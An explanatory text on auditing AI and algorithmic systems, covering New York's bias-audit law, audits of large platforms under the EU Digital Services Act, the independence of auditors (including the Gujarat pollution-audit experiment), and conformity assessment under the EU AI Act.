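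The audit centres on the impact ratio, which compares each sex and each racial or ethnic category with the most successful one. The formula has two versions, which Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* sets out. For a tool that selects people,

impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor first finds the median score of all applicants. A category's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above that median, and

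impact ratio = scoring rate of the category ÷ scoring rate of the highest-scoring category.

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 150 men and 70 women on to a recruiter. The selection rates are 25 per cent for men and 17.5 per cent for women, so the women's impact ratio is 17.5 ÷ 25 = 0.70. American employment lawyers often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.80, like this one, suggests possible discrimination.

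If the tool gives scores instead, and 310 men and 190 women score above the median, the scoring rates are 51.7 and 47.5 per cent. The women's ratio is then 0.92, which looks harmless. But if the recruiter interviews only the 220 applicants with the highest scores, and 150 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is again 0.70. The published audit would still report 0.92, because the formula uses the median and not the employer's own cut-off.

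### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio does not measure whether the tool picks the right people. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and half of each group is qualified. The tool passes 150 men, all qualified, and 100 women, only 50 of them qualified. Both selection rates are 25 per cent, so the ratio is a perfect 1.00. Yet the tool passes 50 per cent of the qualified men and only 25 per cent of the qualified women. ProPublica compared error rates of this kind for COMPAS, but the New York calculation requires no data on who is qualified.

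An auditor may exclude a category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, such as 15 applicants from one ethnic group among 1,000. A group of 25 stays in, but a single decision changes its ratio considerably. If the most successful group passes at 25 per cent, five successes among the 25 give a ratio of 0.80, and four give 0.64. The report must state how many applicants are in an unknown category, but the ratios exclude them. The calculation also omits age and disability, so a tool could reject most older applicants and still have excellent published figures.

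*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the New York law as a case study, points out that the rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may also exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if the published report discloses the choice. Even companies that sell these audits have found the rules difficult. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe building compliance software at the auditing company Eticas and list problems with the reliability of the data, the range of groups covered and the impact ratio itself.

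The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has met the audit duty and may keep using the tool, although it might lose a discrimination case under other laws.

### Few employers published anything

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 per cent).

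These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use automated tools, and those that do have considerable discretion to decide whether their tools fall under the law's definition. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or had nothing to report, a situation the study calls "null compliance". Nearly all the audits the students found had ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair, but an employer with a bad result also has an incentive to decide that the law does not cover its tool.

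A later, broader search had a similar outcome. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every public report they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

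In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The city had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found 17 potential cases. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons.

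The city had the most trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a summary from the Comptroller's office reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Enforcement mattered most for these employers, since applicants had no way of knowing they had grounds to complain. The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

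### The Digital Services Act: every large platform, every year

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services, avoids the problem of employers deciding for themselves whether a law applies to them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large", and Article 37 requires each of these to commission and pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. All 19 platforms and search engines in the first group did so in late 2024. Smaller platforms have many of the same duties under the DSA but do not have to be audited.

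The audits are also much broader than New York's. They cover how a platform handles reports of illegal content, what it tells users about advertising, how it protects minors and how it assesses "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or public health. They extend to recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts or videos each user sees. Platforms must explain the main parameters of these systems and offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user.

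Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, as Albert (2025) notes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The social network X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a specialist company. For each obligation the auditor gives an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative, or declines to give one. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, counted the first-round results, of which these are a selection:

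| Platform | Auditor | Complied | Partly complied | Did not comply | No verdict because of a Commission investigation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Holistic AI | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple App Store | EY | 77 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| X | FTI | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Zalando | Deloitte | 64 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| YouTube | EY | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TikTok | KPMG | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
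| Facebook | EY | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| AliExpress | KPMG | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Booking.com | Deloitte | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |

These results are not a sound basis for ranking platforms. Of the 57 inconclusive findings across all 19 audits, 55 came from audits of Deloitte's four clients. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) gives one reason. Zalando's auditor declined to give an opinion on duties that nobody could yet test, such as cooperation with dispute-settlement bodies before the Commission had published a list of them. Other auditors left such duties out of scope or gave a positive opinion. "Partly complied" also needs careful reading, because the YouTube audit that Google published in 2024 classes it as a form of negative opinion.

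Results looked better in the second round of audits, in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services and finds that positive opinions rose from 72 to 79 per cent of obligations and negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent, excluding obligations on which auditors gave no opinion. Most services still received a negative overall verdict (19 of 23, compared with 16 of 19 in the first round), because failing a few obligations can be enough. In the second round, services most often failed the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they had reported and how they could challenge the decision. Negative opinions on this duty rose from 15 to 43 per cent.

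KPMG calls the trend a steady improvement, though it audits some of these platforms itself. Wikipedia's results are a reason for caution, since the same auditor gave it no negative opinions in the first round and the highest share of negative opinions of any service in the second. Part of the increase may come from how KPMG counted. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation in the article.

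### Whose standard, and what evidence

The DSA obliges platforms to act on some matters "without undue delay" and to suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content, without defining either term. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, expected auditors to explain how they interpreted such terms. In its report on Facebook, EY instead copied the legal text and added Facebook's own definition where there was one. Its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel argues that an auditor who accepts the platform's interpretation checks compliance with that interpretation rather than with the law, as Article 37 requires.

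*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors examined the same recommender-system duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. To check that users could influence what they were shown, EY inspected YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings. It reported that the choice had an effect, but not how large the effect was. At Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that the setting existed and was easy to reach. KPMG said it lacked the evidence to establish whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year.

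TikTok received a negative conclusion where its auditor admitted limits on what it could check, while platforms whose auditors made claims without supporting figures received positive ones. If this pattern holds more widely, it rewards auditors for writing less about those limits. But Solarova and colleagues had only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more testing.

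A check of the settings page can miss whether a user's choice persists. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users on the feed without profiling after they chose it. Holznagel observes that EY did not mention this as a problem. In its YouTube report, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. A reader who sees a positive opinion on recommender systems could easily assume that the auditor had given this assurance.

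Auditors treated children's data in much the same way. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. The auditors of Meta's platforms counted the age a user had typed in as reasonable certainty. EY wrote that YouTube distinguished minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but EY gave no figure.

Solarova and colleagues propose a better method, in which auditors simulate users. An auditor could open two accounts that differ only in the stated age, have both watch the same videos, and compare the advertisements each receives. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, also recommend sampling actual posts and having people assess whether they break the law. Auditors can sample before moderation to see what users try to publish, and afterwards to see what the platform failed to remove. The EU's audit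 rules already require auditors to justify the size and method of their samples, but set no benchmark for either.

### When regulators investigate, auditors step back

The Commission opened formal investigations into several platforms before or during the first audits. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised auditors that they should often give no conclusion on a duty under investigation, because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. EY therefore gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, including the central ones on assessing and reducing systemic risk. Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for withholding an opinion on these grounds. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

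FTI did not follow this advice. It gave opinions on X's risk duties while the Commission was investigating them, and some were negative. For example, X had a policy of leaving more borderline content online but showing it to fewer people. X treated this only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI held that X should also have assessed whether the policy created risk. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the open investigation. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the same industry group, and BDO withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation. KPMG counted no negative opinions on individual obligations for X in that round, compared with nine the year before.

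FTI was stricter than its peers, but it made at least one questionable judgement. It found that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the law requires, although the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary view. After its own investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. An audit can inform such a decision, but the Commission has to reach its own legal findings, and a negative audit opinion does not by itself lead to a fine.

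### The argument for starting with a narrow audit

Defenders of these laws can reply that nobody knew how to do this work before the laws required it. Zornetta documents many of the failings but still calls the platform audits an important first step. She also cites Bhatia and Allen, who consider the first reports valuable mainly as a baseline for later improvement.

Some evidence supports them. Platforms had to put their working definitions in writing, which critics can now dispute. Facebook's audit shows that the company takes "without undue delay" to mean 72 hours when handling complaints, and that a user needs seven violations in a year before it counts them as frequent and imposes a 24-hour block. Auditors have also gained experience under one law that they can use under later ones, such as the EU's AI Act or the audit duty that Illinois adopted in 2026. Holistic AI, for example, audits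 Wikipedia under the DSA and also produced about a fifth of New York's published bias audit reports, by the count in AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*.

Auditors develop only the skills their audits require. In the New York audits, they learned to calculate a ratio, and in the first DSA audits they mostly learned to check documents and internal procedures. Holznagel warns that the habits of the first round could become the standard for later ones.

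Narrow initial rules are easier to defend when someone reviews the results and changes the rules. Canada did this when it tightened the timing of publication, and the Comptroller's report may lead New York to do the same. In the EU, the Commission had not formally addressed whether auditors may withhold opinions during an investigation by December 2025. By then, 17 of the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits had kept the same auditor.

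## 2022–2026: what makes an auditor independent

The platforms that kept the same auditor for both rounds had also chosen it and paid its fees, as the Digital Services Act requires. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared AI audits with audits in finance, health care, transport and other fields, and doubted that an auditor hired this way is independent. They argue that if a company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope, decides what the auditor may see and faces few obligations afterwards, the audit may be no different in practice from a first-party audit.

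The older audit systems had some protections that AI audits mostly lack. All of them gave auditors some access to confidential information. Wherever the audited party chose and paid the auditor, auditors needed accreditation from an official body. Only a minority required auditors to rotate between clients.

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, published the same year, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed the field of AI auditing. They warn that when a company says an outsider has audited its product, nobody can easily verify the claim, because the field has no settled practices or standards. They recommend mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards, with key findings disclosed for peer review. They mention accrediting auditors only as a possibility. They also want auditors to involve the people an AI system is most likely to harm, whom a paying client has little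 reason to invite. Raji co-wrote both works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected authors would be.

### How payment can shape a report

When a company pays its own auditor, the report can become biased at several ordinary stages of the audit, probably without bribery in most cases. The vendor of the hospital triage tool from earlier sections can serve as an example.

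The vendor asks several firms for quotes and can pick one known for being easy to work with. Lenient auditors will therefore get more of the work, even though every auditor may be sincere. Raji and colleagues cite studies that found the same effect in car inspections, where motorists who could choose their inspector chose lenient ones and stopped going to testing stations that failed their cars.

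Next, the vendor and the auditor agree on the scope. The vendor might offer records from its best hospital, or suggest leaving children out of the audit. HireVue, which sells software for automated job interviews, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The audit covered the documentation of a single assessment and included no independent test of HireVue's data or models. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped to frame the questions in its own "cooperative audit".

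An auditor may also lose future contracts if it criticises the vendor. Suppose the vendor brings its auditor £20,000 of profit a year and would stay for five more years if satisfied, so a critical report puts £100,000 at risk. If an overseer uncovers only one false report in 20, an auditor that cares only about money will be honest only if getting caught costs more than £2 million. If the overseer uncovers one in five, that figure falls to £500,000.

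Familiarity may add to this pressure. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. Selling other services to the client can also tempt auditors to be lenient. Emissions-testing stations with more chances to sell such services were more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limits. However, a study of expert reports for takeover targets found no similar loss of quality.

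Finally, the client may control publication. HireVue released the audit results through its own public-relations channels and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the report. A vendor with this control could also withhold an unfavorable report and commission another.

An auditor who takes no fee can face similar pressure. Developers choose whether to let outsiders test their frontier models, and Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator who publishes an embarrassing finding may lose access to the next model.

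### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors. The economists ran it with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where plants with high pollution potential have had to submit an audit every year since 1996. A private auditor visits in three different seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the regulator.

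On paper, the regulator supervised these auditors closely. It recertified them every two years, let no firm audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

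The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 at random for new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. These back-checks determined the auditors' pay in the second year. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

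Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare both groups' reports with actual pollution levels. Under the old rules, 44 per cent of readings from these back-checks exceeded the legal limit, but only about 16 per cent of auditors' readings did, so the auditors reported roughly a third of violations. For airborne particles, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean, compared with only 19 per cent of back-check readings.

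The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to about 5, but did not eliminate them. Under the new rules, 39 per cent of particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement was not simply the result of better auditors joining the scheme.

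About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mainly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Those plants were the most likely to face severe action if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

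Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300. They introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but every auditor in the new group became eligible at the same time. The researchers also doubt that the changes would work alone. Without checks, auditors could accept higher pay without reporting more accurately, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with checks.

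### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. The most obvious difference between AI and the Gujarat case is what auditors measure. A second engineer who samples the same chimney within days of the auditor should get similar numbers, so a large gap is evidence against the auditor.

A second checker can test an AI system's reported error rate in a similar way, within limits. Suppose an honest auditor finds that the triage tool misses 10 per cent of 683 emergencies, and an equally honest checker tests it on 683 others. In 95 per cent of such comparisons, chance would make their results differ by no more than about 3.2 percentage points. The check would probably expose an auditor who had reported 5 per cent instead of 10, but not one who had reported 9.

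Many other AI findings are matters of judgement, such as whether a platform has done enough to protect elections. Evaluators of frontier models do not agree on which threats to test or how to score the results, according to Brundage and colleagues, and developers sometimes change a model during the test. So when two evaluators disagree, an overseer may be unable to tell whether either was dishonest.

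Drawing auditors by lot also requires a reasonably large pool. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, for a small number of developers. In other fields, rules often treat a client that supplies 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees as a threat to independence. A firm whose only work was auditing five frontier developers for equal fees would get 20 per cent of its income from each. Changing auditors every year would also be wasteful, since each new one would have to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases.

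The fall in emissions depended on penalties as well as honest reports, and New York's hiring law has no penalty for a bad ratio.

In other respects, New York's hiring tools are more like the Gujarat plants than frontier models are. Many employers have to report the same simple ratio, and a second auditor could recalculate it from the same data without rare expertise. Back-checks could help show whether the tools with good published ratios were fair or their auditors were lenient, but they would provide no information about employers that published no audit.

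### Accounting after Enron, and the Boeing 737 MAX

American companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, and the government has tried to limit the conflict of interest by supervising the auditors. It adopted this approach after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for both audits and consulting. Raji and colleagues write that many people believe this double income, and Andersen's fear of losing it, contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion.

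In 2002 the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, inspects auditors' work, investigates them and sets fines. The Act also restricted the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and required the partner who leads an audit to hand over to a colleague after a set period. Three former heads of the American stock-market regulator wanted to require companies to change the whole audit firm, but that proposal failed.

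Some evidence suggests that inspection improves audits. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect produced better audits than those it could not inspect, who mostly worked for foreign companies. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. The case for changing the lead partner is mixed. One study found few benefits apart from more corrections to past accounts in the first two years after a change, which suggests that new partners catch old mistakes. An auditor who stays longer also understands the client better.

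The PCAOB did not solve every problem with auditing. Brundage and colleagues say that financial auditing had turned into rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis, which came six years after Congress created the board. A supervisor of auditors also can't do much about the expectations gap, which exists even when auditors are honest.

Aviation relies on outside auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests of whole systems as well as their parts. Even so, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites analyses which found that an update to the control software had gone into service without adequate review, and that pilots lacked the training to counter the resulting errors. An independent auditor offers little protection against a change that nobody reviews properly,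 and companies that update an AI model after its audit run the same risk.

### Remedies and their costs

By September 2026, proposals for outside assessment of AI had multiplied, including state laws, bills in Congress and White House action. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes designs that range from private organisations that certify models to a single semi-independent testing body. Some would place outsiders inside AI companies. The Center, an American digital rights non-profit, warns that a poor design could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

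Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest. Auditors would publish their fees, shareholdings and contract terms so that readers could judge how much to trust a report. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for an auditor who accepts weak terms. But an auditor who has disclosed a conflict still has the same financial reason to please the client.

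Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors, but it does not guarantee honest reports. In Gujarat, the regulator had certified all the auditors who filed false reports under the old rules. Neither the three-year limit on working for one client nor the threat of losing their certificates had kept them honest, so auditors also need to face a realistic chance of getting caught.

Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before they move between an AI company and its auditor, would exclude many of the few available experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which recent employees could answer narrow technical questions as subcontractors while somebody else leads the audit. They also suggest that the lead auditor should own no shares in the audited company and that other team members should disclose theirs. These compromises keep more expertise in the audit but sacrifice some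 independence, since a lead auditor may depend heavily on a specialist who has a stake in the result.

Raji and colleagues favour having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. Either would weaken the company's influence over the report. However, a company would have to reveal its secrets to a firm it had not chosen, and the fund's managers would have to set the right fee. Auditors will skip work if the fee is too low, as they did in Gujarat, and the fund may just pay more for the same reports if the fee is generous but its managers never check the auditors' work.

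A levy on the industry could finance such a fund. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers or large business customers. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate estimates of risk, but only for losses they cover. A bank that pays to audit a model might likewise care more about its own losses than about harm to strangers. Brundage and colleagues endorse none of these options because there is so little evidence beyond Gujarat. They call for progress on alternatives to the auditee-pays model by the end of 2026.

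Both groups support an overseer modelled on the PCAOB. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit that would write standards for government approval, examine audits and revoke the accreditation of auditors who do poor work. Raji had earlier made a similar proposal, described in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, and combined it with a national incident-reporting system so that auditors would know where to look first.

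An overseer could do back-checks even if companies still chose and paid their auditors. In the triage example, raising the chance of detection from one in 20 to one in five reduced the necessary penalty by three-quarters. But the overseer would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and the AI companies, and might grow too close to the industry.

### Independence in degrees

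These remedies would leave some auditors more independent than others, but professional codes usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. They designed the grades for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and for audits in which the auditor may use AI.

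| Grade | Control and payment | AI components the auditor shares with the audited system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator, or the agent itself, reviews its own work | Same model, version and tools | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation does the audit | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the AI provider could alter |
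| 2 | The audited company pays an outside organisation | Different maker, model family and tools | Signed records, with an outside witness who would reveal later changes |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared trained component, or a fixed check that anyone can repeat | Records from secure hardware that proves which program produced them |

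An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An audit gets 0 when the auditor uses the company's own model to examine the company's unverified reports, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that most third-party audits of algorithms today would get 2 for control and payment. They provisionally accept that grade for high-risk systems, but would require somebody other than the audited company to pay for audits of safety-critical ones.

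The scale for shared components covers a problem that financial auditors never had. If the auditor's AI comes from the same model family as the system under audit, both may overlook the same faults. Suppose each misses 10 per cent of faults, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The share of faults that both miss is

0.10 × 0.10 + *ρ* × 0.10 × 0.90.

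If the two systems' misses are unrelated, 1 per cent of faults get past both. If the misses are identical, 10 per cent do, and the auditor's AI adds nothing. Using models from different makers helps only partly. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. That implies a correlation (*ρ*) of about 0.44, at which about 5 per cent of faults would get past both systems. Those judges were scoring AI-written answers, not conducting audits, so the figure is only a rough guide.

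Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different kinds of audit would reveal, but they assume the key inputs instead of measuring them. Their figures imply that an auditor paid by the audited company will report 90 per cent of the faults it detects. In Gujarat under the old rules, such auditors revealed only about a third of violations, partly because some had probably never taken the readings. The assumption may therefore be much too generous for a poorly supervised market. Ghanem and Al-Bander also acknowledge a weakness in the lowest-grade rule, which is that a 2 for payment and a 2 for evidence need not offer equal protection.

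Some published work on AI audits does not say who the auditor is, which makes the auditor's independence hard to grade. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and studied the 58 that dealt with how the parts of an AI system work together, or how the system interacts with other systems and its surroundings. More than half specified no auditor role, and most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor. Fewer than 5 per cent of the documents referred to an established standard or certification.

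About two-thirds of the 58 documents proposed a method without applying an existing one, so the review is better evidence of how researchers imagine these audits than of what companies buy. Developers took part in 47 per cent of the audits, especially where the work required access to the data or the model, which suggests that the need for access is one reason outsiders are missing.

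## 2021–2026: the European Union certifies AI under product-safety law

The European Union had a system for approving product assessors long before it regulated AI. The maker of a lift or a pacemaker hires a private assessor, called a notified body, which a public authority has already confirmed is competent and independent. The maker then declares that the product complies with the law and puts the CE mark on it. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and which came into force in August 2024, extends this system to AI that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act calls such systems high-risk, though most of them will never be assessed by a notified body.

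### Why AI went into product law

Many AI systems are parts of products that the EU already regulates. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces the Act's design to Commission papers that came before the first draft. In those papers, the Commission aimed to spare manufacturers two assessments of the same product. Most EU product laws follow a common template, with shared definitions and eight standard assessment procedures. Legislators could therefore add AI requirements to assessments that were already required.

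Product-safety law suits lifts better than hiring software, because an inspector can measure whether a lift's brakes hold but has no comparable test for whether software treats job applicants fairly. The AI Act therefore uses two lists. One covers AI in regulated products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The other, Annex III, covers sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.

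*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the Act's product list in July 2026. The Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

### A CV-screening tool, from classification to monitoring

A company that sells software for ranking job applications starts by classifying it. Annex III lists software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, but a system can be exempt if it has no material influence on decisions. Software that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. A tool that profiles people is always high-risk, so a ranking tool is unlikely to be exempt. As in New York, the company makes this judgement itself, but if it claims the exemption, it must register the system and document its reasoning, which an authority can ask to see. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) summarises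 the Commission's draft guidelines on where the thresholds lie.

Next, for risk management, the vendor lists foreseeable harms, such as rejecting women who took career breaks, estimates how likely and severe they are, and reduces them. It must test the tool against measures and thresholds that it chose in advance, but the Act does not specify which, so one vendor might use New York's impact ratio and another might compare error rates.

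Tests for bias often require data on ethnicity or health, but European data protection law normally prohibits processing it. The Act lets vendors process such data if the tests strictly require it and no other data would work. They may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

The vendor then compiles a technical file describing the tool's purpose, design, training data, test results and known limits. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The vendor also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and handling data and failures, much like those covered by ISO/IEC 42001.

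The vendor of a CV-screening tool carries out the conformity assessment alone, which makes it a first-party assessment by the definitions in this field. The Act's term for this is internal control, and Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the text. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical file against the legal requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring plan match the file.

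If the vendor is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. It can also pay for an outside review, such as the voluntary one sold by the German testing company TÜV SÜD, but the vendor still issues the declaration and affixes the marking on its own responsibility. An employer who sees the CE marking on a hiring tool therefore cannot infer that anyone outside the vendor has tested it.

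After the sale, the vendor must collect data on the tool's performance under a monitoring plan and report serious incidents. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. National market surveillance authorities can demand the file and take the tool off the market, but they might not examine the tool until somebody complains, and rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part.

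### Remote biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means picking a person out at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. It does not include unlocking a phone with one's own face. The Act bans the police from using it live in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims, and treats most other uses as high-risk.

A company whose software recognises barred gamblers at a casino door, in a country that allows this, follows the same steps as the CV vendor until the assessment. If the company has fully applied harmonised standards (official European technical standards) that cover all the requirements, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise, it must use a notified body.

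The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the notified body to examine the quality management system and the technical file, and to keep the quality management system under surveillance afterwards. Where its task requires, the body gets full access to the training and test data. It can demand more tests and must run its own if the vendor's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. At each step, it must show that it needs the material. The outsiders who tested COMPAS and the face classifiers of 2017 had no comparable powers.

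The casino vendor chooses its notified body and pays it, so the conflict of interest from the previous section remains. The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. For those systems, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place, so the vendor can't choose its assessor.

The European Union's 2026 amendments created another exception. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act at EU level, now supervises most systems whose vendor also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI within very large online platforms. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and can lose the assignment immediately for poor work. The vendor still pays but doesn't choose the auditor, much as Raji and colleagues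 had proposed for AI audits generally. The exception will apply to few systems, because most of those the AI Office supervises either fall under internal control or are not high-risk.

### The triage tool as a medical device

The hospital triage tool from earlier sections is on both of the Act's lists. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, which would require only internal control. But software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually also a medical device, and most such devices need assessment by a notified body. When both apply, the amended Act requires the vendor to follow the medical-device procedure.

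One notified body can then check the tool against both laws. It reviews the clinical evidence that device law requires and checks whether the tool meets the AI requirements on data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The vendor may add its AI procedures to the quality management system it already runs for medical devices.

Until July 2026, it was unclear how thorough that check would be. Jacobs and colleagues found that some product procedures under the original Act let an assessor examine an AI system without examining the organisation behind it. They considered this inadequate for systems that keep learning or whose workings are opaque, because a single inspection cannot establish how the maker will respond when the system's behaviour changes. The Commission's proposed amendment would have required a check of the organisation but dropped the rules on examining the system's technical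 file, so in some cases an assessor could have approved a system without testing or inspecting it. The final text requires assessors to examine both the organisation and the technical file, and adds surveillance of the quality management system.

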